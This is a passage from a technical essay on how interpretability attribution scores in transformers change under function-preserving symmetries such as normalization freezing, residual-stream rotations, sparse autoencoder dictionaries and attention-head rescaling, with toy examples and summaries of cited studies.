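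Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by suppressing or amplifying features and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the changed feature but much worse further on. The frozen divisors could be responsible, but so could the frozen attention and the imperfect transcoders.

Two studies have measured the part of the effect that freezing the normalization leaves out. Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen direct logit attribution of every head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and normalized again. Over 1,000 sequences, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect. For a and b in the example, the gap is 40% by the same measure.

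Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, got a much smaller figure. They deleted one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and split the change in the normalized stream into two terms:

n(h) − n(h′) = (h − h′)/r(h) + h′ · (1/r(h) − 1/r(h′))

Here h is the original final stream, h′ is the stream after the deletion, and n(h) is h/r(h). The first term is the direct change with the divisor frozen, and the second comes from rescaling. When we delete b in the example, all of the −0.566 comes from the rescaling term. In open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the rescaling term was only 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term. It opposed the direct term in about half of cases, so leaving it out makes individual scores less accurate without pushing them consistently up or down.

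The two percentages measure different things. Chlenski and colleagues removed parts of the input, which changes the stream in many ways at once, and used the log-odds between two answers as their target. Baroni and colleagues removed single heads, and their formula uses the raw logit. If that logit is near −100, making the normalized stream 1% longer moves it by 1. Nearly all of that movement is common to every token, so the 49% probably overstates the error in explaining GPT-2's predictions.

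### Does freezing give better explanations?

Deleting a component sometimes has little effect because the rest of the network compensates, which researchers call self-repair. Normalization contributes to this by enlarging whatever remains. As an extreme case, suppose two components each write (1.5, 2), so the stream is again (3, 4). If we delete either one, the stream is half as long but points the same way, so the logit stays at 0.849. Each component has a differentiated score of zero and a frozen score of 0.424.

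Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIM* that both components deserve credit here, like two soldiers in a firing squad whose shots would each have been fatal alone. By the same reasoning, a backup component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit. This is a reasonable view of credit, but someone who wants to know whether they can safely delete one of the two components should prefer the score of zero.

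Their method, GIM, freezes the normalization divisor and makes two other changes to the gradient. It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations, much as AttnLRP does, and it computes the gradient of attention's softmax as if the attention were spread more evenly. They tested it on seven models and six datasets by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the model's output fell. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the output fell by an average of 69% with GIM and 18% with plain gradient times input. GIM did best on most pairs of model and dataset, although AttnLRP beat it on several.

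These results don't isolate the effect of freezing. Edin and colleagues report that the changes help much more together than separately, especially freezing combined with the halved gradients. It isn't obvious why freezing should help at all in a test where the divisor can change with every deletion. Perhaps it helps because the test deletes many tokens in a row, and a gradient at the original input is a poor guide to what happens when most of the input is gone.

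Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, faced the same difficulty in a different setting. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect from a gradient, which is much faster. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, compared with 0.956 under LRP-style rules that included a frozen divisor. The rules also changed how scores pass through other operations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from freezing the divisor. Other researchers have since adopted the approach, including in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which holds both the normalization scale and the attention pattern constant.

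Baroni and colleagues have evidence that normalization is not the main problem for attribution patching. They expected better estimates in a GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm, which many researchers had blamed for the method's errors. On 480 prompts that asked the model to work out which of two people receives an object, the estimates were no better than in a comparable model with LayerNorm. This suggests, but does not establish, that much of RelP's gain came from its other rules. The correlation of 0.956 is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, while Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. They also removed LayerNorm instead of testing attribution patching with a frozen divisor.

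### Taking the division out of the model

If the divisor were the same for every input, the frozen and differentiated scores for the final stream would agree, and both would equal the direct effect of deleting a component. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), from Apollo Research, describes a GPT-2 Small with this property. The method replaces the standard deviation in one group of LayerNorms with a fixed average, trains the model until its loss recovers, and then moves on to the next group. Because each divisor is then a constant, the following weights can absorb it. The final model's loss on OpenWebText was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a GPT-2 Small that kept its LayerNorms and had extra training on the same text.

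Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They removed the LayerNorm layers in smaller steps and added a training term that keeps the stream's size similar across tokens. On a filtered version of the Pile, another large text collection, the resulting models had a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best model with LayerNorm. Longer training did not close the gap. In GPT-2 Small, removing LayerNorm reduced the error in direct logit attribution from 49% to exactly zero.

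However, these exact scores describe a different model, because removing LayerNorm changes both the model's function and its internals. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The new models are also overconfident. The largest had an average loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original, because it failed badly on a very small number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Apollo Research warns that the internal mechanisms may not match those of GPT-2 and recommends its model mainly as a replacement for GPT-2 in interpretability research. An attribution made on one of these models is evidence about the original only if someone also checks it on the original.

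Standard GPT-2 software always applies LayerNorm, so Apollo Research had to neutralize it to release the model. It set ε to 10¹² and made the gains a million times larger. The stream's variance is negligible next to this ε, so the divisor is always about a million, and the larger gains cancel it. Ali and colleagues' fraction, ε/(ε + variance), is then almost exactly 1, so scores computed by differentiating through LayerNorm keep their full sum.

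### A different scale at every depth

Layer normalization's invariance to scale also affects methods that compare one depth of a network with another. Mazaheri's study uses a Jacobian lens, which estimates which tokens an intermediate layer's stream disposes the model to output. For each layer ℓ, the lens has a matrix J_ℓ, the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream after that layer. The lens ranks tokens by multiplying the layer's stream by J_ℓ, normalizing the result and applying the unembedding.

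Suppose we want the stream after each layer to be a_ℓ times its original value, for any positive numbers a_ℓ we like. In the original network, with F_ℓ for what block ℓ computes and n for normalization,

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(n(h_(ℓ−1)))

In the new network, we multiply the block's output weights by a_(ℓ−1), and then multiply the whole sum, old stream included, by a_ℓ/a_(ℓ−1). If the stream enters the block as a_(ℓ−1)h_(ℓ−1), the normalization removes the factor and the block computes the same F_ℓ as before. The sum is then a_(ℓ−1)h_ℓ, and the last multiplication turns it into a_ℓh_ℓ. The final normalization removes the last factor, a_final, so the logits don't change. The lens matrix does:

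new J_ℓ = (a_final/a_ℓ) · J_ℓ

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. No logit changed by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the average diagonal entry of the lens matrix exactly doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20. The check needs float32 because in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, rounding alone made the results drift by about 3%.

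Any statistic that grows with the size of J_ℓ, such as its average diagonal entry, can therefore rise or fall from layer to layer with no change in what the model does. The token rankings don't change, because the product of the new matrix and the new stream differs from the old product only by the factor a_final, which the normalization removes. Gradient times contribution doesn't change either, since the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the contribution grows. A lens with a learned bias would need refitting, because the bias doesn't scale with the stream.

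Mazaheri acknowledges that multiplying the old stream by a_ℓ/a_(ℓ−1) requires a multiplier on the skip connection, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have. The new network therefore computes the same function with a slightly different architecture, as with van Nierop's separate rotations for each block. Using one factor for all depths avoids the extra multipliers, but then a_final/a_ℓ is 1 and the lens matrices don't change.

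Because the ordinary architecture doesn't allow this particular rewriting, raw Jacobian sizes can describe how one network stores its activations. They don't show that one layer influences the output more strongly than another, because the size of J_ℓ measures the effect of a one-unit change, which is relatively larger when the stream vector is shorter. To compare changes of the same relative size, we can multiply J_ℓ by the stream's typical length at layer ℓ and divide by its typical final length. This also cancels the factor a_final/a_ℓ.

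## Does a single coordinate of the residual stream have a meaningful score?

Researchers sometimes rank residual-stream coordinates by their importance to an output, scoring each one by its activation times its gradient. Rotating the stream changes these scores without changing what the model computes. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with activation (2, 0) and gradient (3, 1). The products are 6 and 0, so the first coordinate accounts for the whole total. A 45-degree rotation turns the activation into (√2, √2) and the gradient into (√2, 2√2), and the products become 2 and 4. The total is still 6, but the second coordinate now ranks first.

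### How far can a rotation move the scores?

Write h for the activation and g for the gradient. The score of a coordinate whose axis is the unit vector u is (h · u)(g · u). A rotation chooses a new set of perpendicular axes, and over all possible choices of u the score ranges from

(h · g − |h||g|)/2 to (h · g + |h||g|)/2

In the example, h · g is 6 and |h||g| is about 6.32, so a single coordinate can score anything from −0.16 to 6.16. The range is wider relative to the total when the angle between the activation and gradient is larger. If we differentiate through the final normalization, the total h · g is zero, but one coordinate can still have a large positive or negative score.

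Some rotation always gives every coordinate the same score. If one coordinate scores above the average and another scores below it, rotating the two into each other by 90 degrees swaps their scores, so at some angle in between, the first one has the average score. We can then leave that coordinate alone and repeat the step with the others. In the example, both coordinates would score 3. The same argument works for scores averaged over a whole dataset, so using more inputs doesn't solve the problem. If ten coordinates out of 4,096 account for most of an effect, that concentration depends partly on the choice of axes.

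### What stays the same

A score for a whole vector doesn't depend on the axes. If a head or MLP writes c to the stream, its score is c · g, and a rotation Q leaves this unchanged because (cQ) · (gQ) = c · g. Suppose two components wrote (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to the activation (2, 0):

| What we score | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Coordinate 2 | 0 | 4 |
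| Whole activation | 6 | 6 |
| Component that wrote (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Component that wrote (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| The direction that was originally axis 1 | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows that the original score of 6 is still there after the rotation, but it now belongs to the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) instead of a coordinate. We can also score a subspace by projecting the activation onto it and taking the dot product with the gradient. This score is the same in any rotated coordinates, as long as we rotate the subspace along with the activation and gradient.

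Whether a direction or subspace depends on the coordinates is determined by how we pick it. The average difference between a model's activations on positive and negative film reviews is the same direction in any coordinates, but "the first ten coordinates" picks out a different subspace in each rotated copy of the model.

### Relabelling the coordinates of real models

Signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs, are a milder change than general rotations. The signs cancel when we multiply activation by gradient, so only the order of the scores changes. Sweeney applied random signed permutations to four decoder language models and compared the top ten coordinates by activation times gradient before and after. The logits changed by at most about 0.00002. None of the original ten coordinate numbers appeared in the new top ten, but all ten matched after reversing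 the reordering.

This follows from the algebra. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random relabelling would leave an average of only about 0.02 numbers out of ten in the list. The experiment mainly confirms that someone with a record of the relabelling can undo it. A general rotation mixes the coordinates, so no list of new numbers can be mapped back to the old ones. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal changes that always turn an edit of k coordinates into another edit of k coordinates.

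Coordinate numbers are more reliable among models trained from the same base model. Sweeney used activations to match coordinates between several base models and their further-trained versions, and 96.2% to 100% of coordinates matched the one with the same number. So it is usually reasonable to compare coordinate 17 in a base model with coordinate 17 in its instruction-tuned version. The same comparison is not justified for two models trained from different random starting points.

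### When shuffling brings the axes back

A method can depend on the axes even if it never reports a coordinate. Karasan studied a pipeline that uses a model's activations to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The pipeline finds the principal components of the passage's activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It keeps the leading components, measures how much of the answer's activations lie within them, and classifies the passage by comparing that amount with a threshold.

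The pipeline uses parallel analysis to choose how many principal components to keep. It repeatedly shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens, independently of the other coordinates, and recomputes the principal components each time. It keeps an original component only if its variance is larger than the corresponding variance in nearly all the shuffled copies.

The variances along the principal components don't depend on the choice of axes, but the variances after shuffling do. Shuffling keeps the variance of each coordinate and destroys the relationships between coordinates. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1. Apart from sampling noise, the top component has a variance of 9 in both the real and the shuffled data, so the method keeps no components. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 5 and the covariance between them is 4. The real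 components still have variances of 9 and 1, but the shuffled components both have variances of about 5, so the method keeps one component.

Karasan tested this on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters (three Qwen models, one SmolLM2 and one Pythia), using questions about company filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Karasan applied five function-preserving transformations to each model and tested each transformation on all three question sets, giving 75 comparisons from 25 distinct transformations. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of passages and the final classification changed for 26%. The count typically changed by only about 2 out of 39, but this and the other effects of the rotation were enough to reverse many classifications.

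The full pipeline also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which depends on the axes too. To isolate the effect of shuffling, Karasan removed that step and tested 1,200 passages on the four RMSNorm models, using one rotation per model. The rotation then changed the spectrum only by rounding error, but it changed the component count for 1,141 passages. In a separate control, Karasan ran the full pipeline without rotating the coordinates, using a new random seed for the shuffles. The count changed for only 74 of 1,200 passages, and no classification changed.

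A better shuffling scheme can't fix this. Karasan proves that a method that builds its comparison data only from the activations cannot keep each coordinate's distribution exactly, give consistent results under every rotation, and change the covariance all at once. We can give up the first requirement by using Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. We can also avoid shuffling. Karasan did this with two alternative scores that use only dot products between activation vectors, and rotation changed them by less than 0.0000001. Given one passage with the evidence and one without, the alternatives ranked them correctly about 70% and 71% of the time, compared with 70% for the original score (medians over 15 combinations of model and question set).

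The component count is not an attribution score, and all five models are small. But shuffling or standardizing individual coordinates is also common in attribution pipelines, and either one can make the result depend on the axes even if every other step is invariant.

### Is cosine similarity safe?

The cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the angle between them, so it stays the same if we rotate both. It is therefore a better way to compare two directions in one residual stream than counting the coordinates they share. But some other symmetries of a transformer stretch space, and these can change the cosine.

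Suppose the unembedding columns for two tokens are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is zero. If the final normalization has gains of 2 and 1, absorbing them into the unembedding changes the columns to (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6, without changing the model's outputs. Inside an attention head, any invertible matrix is an allowed change of basis, so the cosine between two value vectors is even less constrained.

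Comparing vectors from different models by cosine requires the models to use the same coordinates. Suppose we move a direction to a relabelled copy of an RMSNorm model and put every coordinate in the right place but forget the sign flips. Sweeney calculates that if the signs are random, the cosine between the result and the correct direction is zero on average. Sweeney also tested this mistake on an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained to make Qwen2.5-1.5B classify sentiment. A relabelled copy of the model classified 94.4% of examples correctly when the adapter was moved with the correct signs, and 52.3% without them, about the same as with no adapter.

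### Does training single out particular axes?

So far, we have treated rotated copies of a model as equally good descriptions of it. One defense of single-coordinate scores is that training produces one particular copy, whose axes may be special. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes a version of this argument. According to the summary of this line of work in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), some transformer operations and optimizers such as Adam act on each coordinate separately, which may encourage features to line up with the axes.

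A two-dimensional example shows how Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so on the first step every weight moves by about the same amount. Suppose a weight vector that writes to the stream has the gradient (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves it along (3, 1), and rotating the network first doesn't change where it ends up. Adam moves it along (1, 1). In a copy rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (√2, 2√2), and Adam again moves the weights along (1, 1), which is (√2, 0) in the original coordinates. So two copies that compute the same function before the step move in directions 45 degrees apart.

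Training with Adam can therefore favour the axes even if the model's function doesn't depend on them. Relabelling coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect training in this way, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate. Sweeney proves that these are the only orthogonal changes of coordinates always compatible with the information that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, stores about past gradients.

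If training makes the axes meaningful, separately trained models might end up with similar axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine Pythia-70m models trained with different random seeds. For each of eight pairs, McCann found the rotation that best maps one model's activations to the other's at seven points in the residual stream. These rotations' average distance from the identity was 31.99, compared with the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Their eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations. McCann concludes that the models' coordinate systems are related by what amounts to a random rotation.

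However, these two tests would give nearly the same results if the models had identical axes in a different order. A random reordering of 512 coordinates is also about 32 from the identity matrix, and its eigenvalues are also spread evenly. The distance from the fitted rotation to the nearest reordering does test for shared axes, and it was 29.6. McCann attributes the small drop from 32.0 to choosing the best reordering from a huge number of candidates. By my rough calculation, a random rotation should be at least 29.8 from the nearest reordering, so there may be a trace of shared axes, although allowing sign flips in the match could also explain the difference.

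De Varda and colleagues tested the axes by recording the residual streams of 12 language models on 627 sentences. They compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one of the models.

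The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs. They also did better than rotated ones at matching human brain responses to sentences and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. But in every comparison, a rotation chosen to make the axes match did much better than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

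The studies differ in ways that explain much of the apparent disagreement:

| | McCann | De Varda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine seeds of Pythia-70m | 12 models from six families |
| What they compare | The fitted rotation with a random one | Original axes with randomly rotated axes |
| Sensitive to shared axes in a different order? | Only through the distance to the nearest reordering | Yes |
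| Result | Looks like a random rotation | Original axes better by about 0.02 |

De Varda and colleagues also compared Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes including the 70-million-parameter one that McCann used. Before training, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end of training it had grown at all five sizes and averaged 0.014. A rotation with such a weak preference for the axes would still pass most tests for randomness, so these measurements don't conflict with McCann's. But such tests can't establish McCann's claim that the rotation is uniformly random.

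The agreement that exists may come from a small share of the coordinates. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which were pretrained separately, and found that only 28 of 896 coordinates matched the same partner, with a consistent sign, on three kinds of text. For the ten pairs whose coordinates had opposite signs, Sweeney pushed one coordinate in each model by eight standard deviations and compared the effects on the logits. The effects had an average correlation of 0.185 when the pushes had opposite signs, in line with the match, and −0.010 when they had the same sign. Pushing a random coordinate gave 0.022.

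The theoretical case for shared axes is stronger for MLP neurons than for the residual stream. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) study networks that apply a relu or a similar function to each unit separately. A relu has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the kink or move it to another direction. They prove that if linear maps (plus constants) relate two such networks both before and after the nonlinearity, every unit that the task uses has a matching unit in the other network, up to scale. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so the theorem doesn't explain the weak preference there. De Varda and colleagues suggest that stream coordinates may inherit the preference from the MLP neurons that write to them, with Adam also contributing, but they haven't tested this.

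None of these comparisons between models' axes used attribution scores. They give some reason to treat a model's original axes as slightly more informative than random ones, but an advantage of 0.02 in correlation is too small to justify treating a coordinate as a unit of the model's computation just because it scores highly. That would require separate evidence about that coordinate, such as an intervention whose effects match what it supposedly represents.

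### Do sparse autoencoders remove the problem?

Researchers can score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature, and most of these activations are zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's decoder vector and adds up the results. If feature i has activation f_i and decoder vector d_i, its score is f_i(d_i · g).

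These feature scores do not depend on the axes, provided we rotate the autoencoder together with the model. Sweeney proves that if we relabel the coordinates and rewrite the encoder and decoder to match, every feature activation and the training loss stay the same. The proof only uses QQᵀ = I, so it also covers general rotations. The decoder vector and the gradient rotate together, so their dot product stays the same. A feature's index is still arbitrary, because we can reorder the dictionary without changing anything else.

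A new autoencoder trained on the rotated model may not learn the rotated version of the old dictionary. That version would be exactly as good as before, but Adam can take a different path in the new coordinates and arrive at a different dictionary.

#### Feature scale and decoder length

We can rescale a relu autoencoder much like the toy network, by multiplying a feature's encoder weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its decoder vector by the same number. A feature with activation 4 and decoder vector (0.5, 0) adds (2, 0) to the reconstruction, and so does one with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0). With the gradient (3, 1), both have a score of 6, but ranking features by activation alone would rank the first one higher.

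This freedom also causes trouble in training, which usually penalizes large feature activations to keep the features sparse. The autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors. An activation of 0.02 with the decoder vector (100, 0) gives the same reconstruction as an activation of 2 with (1, 0), at a hundredth of the penalty. The usual solution, which McCann also uses, is to fix every decoder vector's length at 1, so that a feature's activation is the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations, so rescaling one feature can change which features they keep, and this symmetry no longer holds.

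#### More than one dictionary

Fixing the scale doesn't determine which features the dictionary contains. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, 1). One dictionary has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both have an activation of 1 and get scores of 3 and 1. Another has the single feature (1/√2, 1/√2), with an activation of √2 and a score of 4. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, and the total score is the same. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary (1.41 compared with 2), but the first does better on inputs where its two features occur separately. A dictionary large enough to contain all three directions could split the credit either way.

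Karasan cites work by Leask and colleagues (2025) showing that the features of sparse autoencoders need not form a unique or complete set of units. Sweeney cites a 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Sweeney notes that such differences can come from the optimization, the order of the training data, or one feature splitting into several, and that a map between two models' coordinates can't show which of these is responsible.

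An autoencoder also misses part of the activation. One that Sweeney trained on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B missed about 30% of the variance on new text. The missing part has its own dot product with the gradient, so the feature scores generally don't add up to the score of the whole activation. The same autoencoder missed 67% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which descends from the same base model, while one trained on the math model missed 33%. Descendants mostly keep their parent's coordinates, as we saw above, but that doesn't keep the parent's autoencoder accurate.

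Features are even harder to compare between models with different seeds. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia-70m model and applied it to the others. In the later layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the other models' activations to fit the first model's, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance.

This large recovery doesn't show that the same features are active in both models. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, the autoencoder reconstructed random noise almost as well as real activations when the two had the same mean and covariance. A more demanding test compares when each feature is active in the two models. By that test, the rotation recovers only part of the agreement between features. For Pythia-70m, the average correlation at each point in the stream rose from between 0.01 and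 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each model and matched their decoder vectors. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine of more than 0.9, which researchers often take as evidence that two models have learned the same features. Such high cosines are hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, because after randomly rotating a dictionary of 4,096 vectors in 512 dimensions, the best match for each vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. However, starting both autoencoders from the same random weights could produce high cosines even if the models had nothing in common, so a high cosine between decoder vectors is not enough to justify applying a feature's score in one model to its match in the other.

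## How far can the importance of a head or weight be changed by rescaling?

Whole attention heads are safer units to score than single coordinates, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change what a head contributes. But some pruning methods rank heads by the size of their weight gradients, which depends on how the weights inside each head are scaled. Kim proves that rescaling alone can produce any ranking of a model's heads without changing what the model computes.

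### Why any ranking is possible

If we multiply a head's W_Q by c and divide its W_K by c, the output stays the same. As in the toy network, the gradients scale inversely to the weights, so the gradient for W_Q is divided by c and the gradient for W_K is multiplied by c.

Take the size of a matrix to be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before rescaling, let a be the squared size of the key gradient and b the squared size of the query gradient. The head's joint score S is the size of the two gradients together:

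S(c)² = ac² + b/c² = (c√a − √b/c)² + 2√(ab)

The squared term on the right can't be negative, so the minimum of S(c) is √(2√(ab)), reached when the two gradients have equal size. S(c) has no upper bound, because it grows without limit as c increases (through ac²) or approaches zero (through b/c²).

Suppose head 1 has a = 4 and b = 1, and head 2 has a = b = 9. Their scores are √5 ≈ 2.24 and √18 ≈ 4.24, so head 2 ranks first. Rescaling only head 1, with c = 3, raises its score to about 6.01, so head 1 now ranks first.

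The same idea works for any number of heads. We choose a number T above every head's floor and assign the scores T + 1, T + 2, T + 3 and so on in any order. Each head can reach its assigned score with a suitable c, so every ranking is possible, including every choice of the top three. The proof requires that both gradients be nonzero for every head and that we can rescale the heads independently. In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share a key matrix can't be rescaled independently, so the proof applies to groups of these heads.

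Kim applied this construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model trained for sentiment classification. Scale factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the importance ranking of the layer's 12 heads while changing no logit by more than 0.000008.

### How much rankings change in trained models

Kim then ran 66 tests on public text classifiers built from DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Each test rescaled either the query–key pairs or the value–output pairs in one layer, with a different factor between 0.125 and 10 for each of the 12 heads. No predicted label changed, but in the median test only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three, which is also the median overlap between two random choices of three heads from 12. In larger sets of tests at these scales, however, the average overlap was between 36% and 51%, compared with 25% by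 chance, so the rankings did retain some information.

Rescaling can also change which MLP units have the largest gradients. Kim rescaled the up branch of the SwiGLU MLPs in three layers of TinyLlama and compared the top 128 of each layer's 5,632 units before and after. In the median layer, only about 35% of the top 128 were the same.

In Kim's ELECTRA example, removing the 22 heads with the smallest gradients reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92% in the copy with the original weights, but only to 94.84% in the rescaled copy. The original copy lost every head in the final layer, while the rescaled copy kept two of them. In a vision model, Kim removed the 22 heads with the largest gradients instead. Accuracy fell from 98.51% to 15.75% with the original scaling and to 89.62% after rescaling, so in this case the original gradients were a better measure of which heads mattered.

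These cases used the widest range of scale factors. Kim also tried factors between 0.5 and 2 on the value–output pairs of three RoBERTa classifiers, removing 15% of all heads each time. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two copies, in percentage points.

| Task | Smallest gradients removed | Largest gradients removed |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.40 | 18.47 |
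| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 17.89 | 7.35 |

The two copies lost different sets of heads in all six cases, but the difference affected accuracy substantially in only three.

Public models are closer to balanced than any of these rescaled copies. In the eight public text and vision classifiers Kim measured, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would make the two matrices in every pair equal in size. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs barely changed its imbalance. A factor of 0.837 can change a joint score by at most about 20%, so rescaling by this much could reorder only heads with fairly similar scores. Kim did not test factors this close to 1. The experiments show that the function a model computes doesn't determine its gradient ranking, but they don't show that the ranking from an untouched checkpoint is mostly due to arbitrary scaling. That risk is greater when a compression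 method has deliberately rescaled the weights.

### Scores that survive rescaling

The most direct remedy is to delete a head's output and measure how far the logits move. This head ablation score uses only the network's outputs, so it is the same for every copy of the network in which we can identify the same head. However, it requires a separate run of the model for each head, and self-repair can make the score small even for a head that matters.

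A score that takes less compute multiplies the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient and combines the results for the head's matrices. Scaling all directions equally cancels, as it did for weight times gradient in the toy network, but stretching only some directions inside the head can still change the score. Suppose a head's value matrix has 1 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its gradient has 3 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their sizes are √2 and 3, and the product is 4.24. If we double the first column of the value matrix and halve the first row of W_O, the head still computes the same function, but the sizes become √5 and 1.5, and the product falls to 3.35.

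*Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses activations instead of weights. It defines a head's importance as the average absolute value of the dot product between the head's output and the loss gradient for that output. This score stays the same after any change of basis inside the head if the software sums the coordinate products before taking the absolute value, but it can change if the software takes absolute values first. With output (1, 1) and gradient (3, −1), the dot product is 2. Adding the absolute values of the coordinate products gives 3 + 1 = 4, but this sum falls to 2 if we rotate the head's coordinates by 45 degrees.

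A third remedy is to balance each pair of matrices before computing gradients. If W_Q has size 8 and W_K has size 2, multiplying W_Q by 0.5 and dividing W_K by 0.5 gives both a size of 4. A rescaled copy with sizes 80 and 0.2 balances to the same pair, so it has the same gradients. Balancing lets researchers keep their existing gradient score, but like the product of sizes, it removes only the effect of scaling.

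Kim also derives a score that is the same after any invertible change of basis inside the head. It measures the gradient for the product of two matrices, such as M = W_V W_O, instead of the gradients for the matrices themselves. The rank of M can't exceed the width of the head, so adjusting W_V and W_O can move M only in certain directions. The score is the size of the part of the gradient that lies in those directions:

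|P_V Z + Z P_O − P_V Z P_O|

Here Z is the gradient with respect to M, P_V is the projection onto the column space of W_V, and P_O is the projection onto the row space of W_O. A change of basis doesn't change these spaces or M, so the score stays the same. Software can compute the score from the ordinary gradients with respect to W_V and W_O, without forming Z.

This score requires that W_V and W_O have full rank and that the loss depend on them only through their product. Rotary embeddings break the second condition for the query–key pair because they insert a position-dependent rotation between W_Q and W_K. The score applies only to the whole head and can't be used to rank directions inside it.

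Kim did not test moving normalization gains into the matrices that follow, and this rescaling affects some of these remedies. Suppose we halve every gain in one layer and double W_Q, W_K and W_V to compensate. The query–key product becomes four times larger and its gradient four times smaller, so the product-matrix score of every head in that layer falls to a quarter. The heads keep their order within the layer but drop in a ranking of the whole network. Balancing doesn't prevent this, because W_Q and W_K have both doubled.

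| Score for a head | Scaling a matrix pair | Any change of basis inside the head | Moving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Effect of deleting the head | Same | Same | Same |
| Weight size × gradient size | Same | Changes | Same only if every gain changes by one factor |
| Gradient size after balancing | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Product-matrix score | Same | Same | Changes |

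Absorbing all the gains before scoring removes the problem in the last column.

In all 66 tests, head ablation, weight size times gradient size, and balancing each ranked the same three heads highest in both copies. The algebra guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that those are the right heads. Kim warns that invariance does not guarantee a useful choice. Balancing led to the same heads being removed from both copies of ELECTRA, but removing them can still harm accuracy.

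Another of Kim's experiments supports the warning. It removed 28 heads from RoBERTa on MRPC in four rounds, each time recomputing the gradients and removing the heads with the smallest ones. Without balancing, the two copies ended at 89.22% and 89.95% accuracy. With balancing, both copies lost the same heads and ended at 88.24%. The drop from 89.22% is only four of the 408 examples, so it doesn't show that balancing is harmful, but making the choice of heads invariant did not improve accuracy.

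### Directions inside a low-rank adapter

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by adding a product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix that stays fixed. If B has r columns and A has r rows, BA is a sum of r pieces, called rank directions, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A. Some methods score rank directions to decide which to delete, or which layers should get more of them.

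Rank directions have no fixed identity, because we can replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A for any invertible G. For example, suppose an adapter has two rank directions that add up to the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). For any number t, we can divide it like this:

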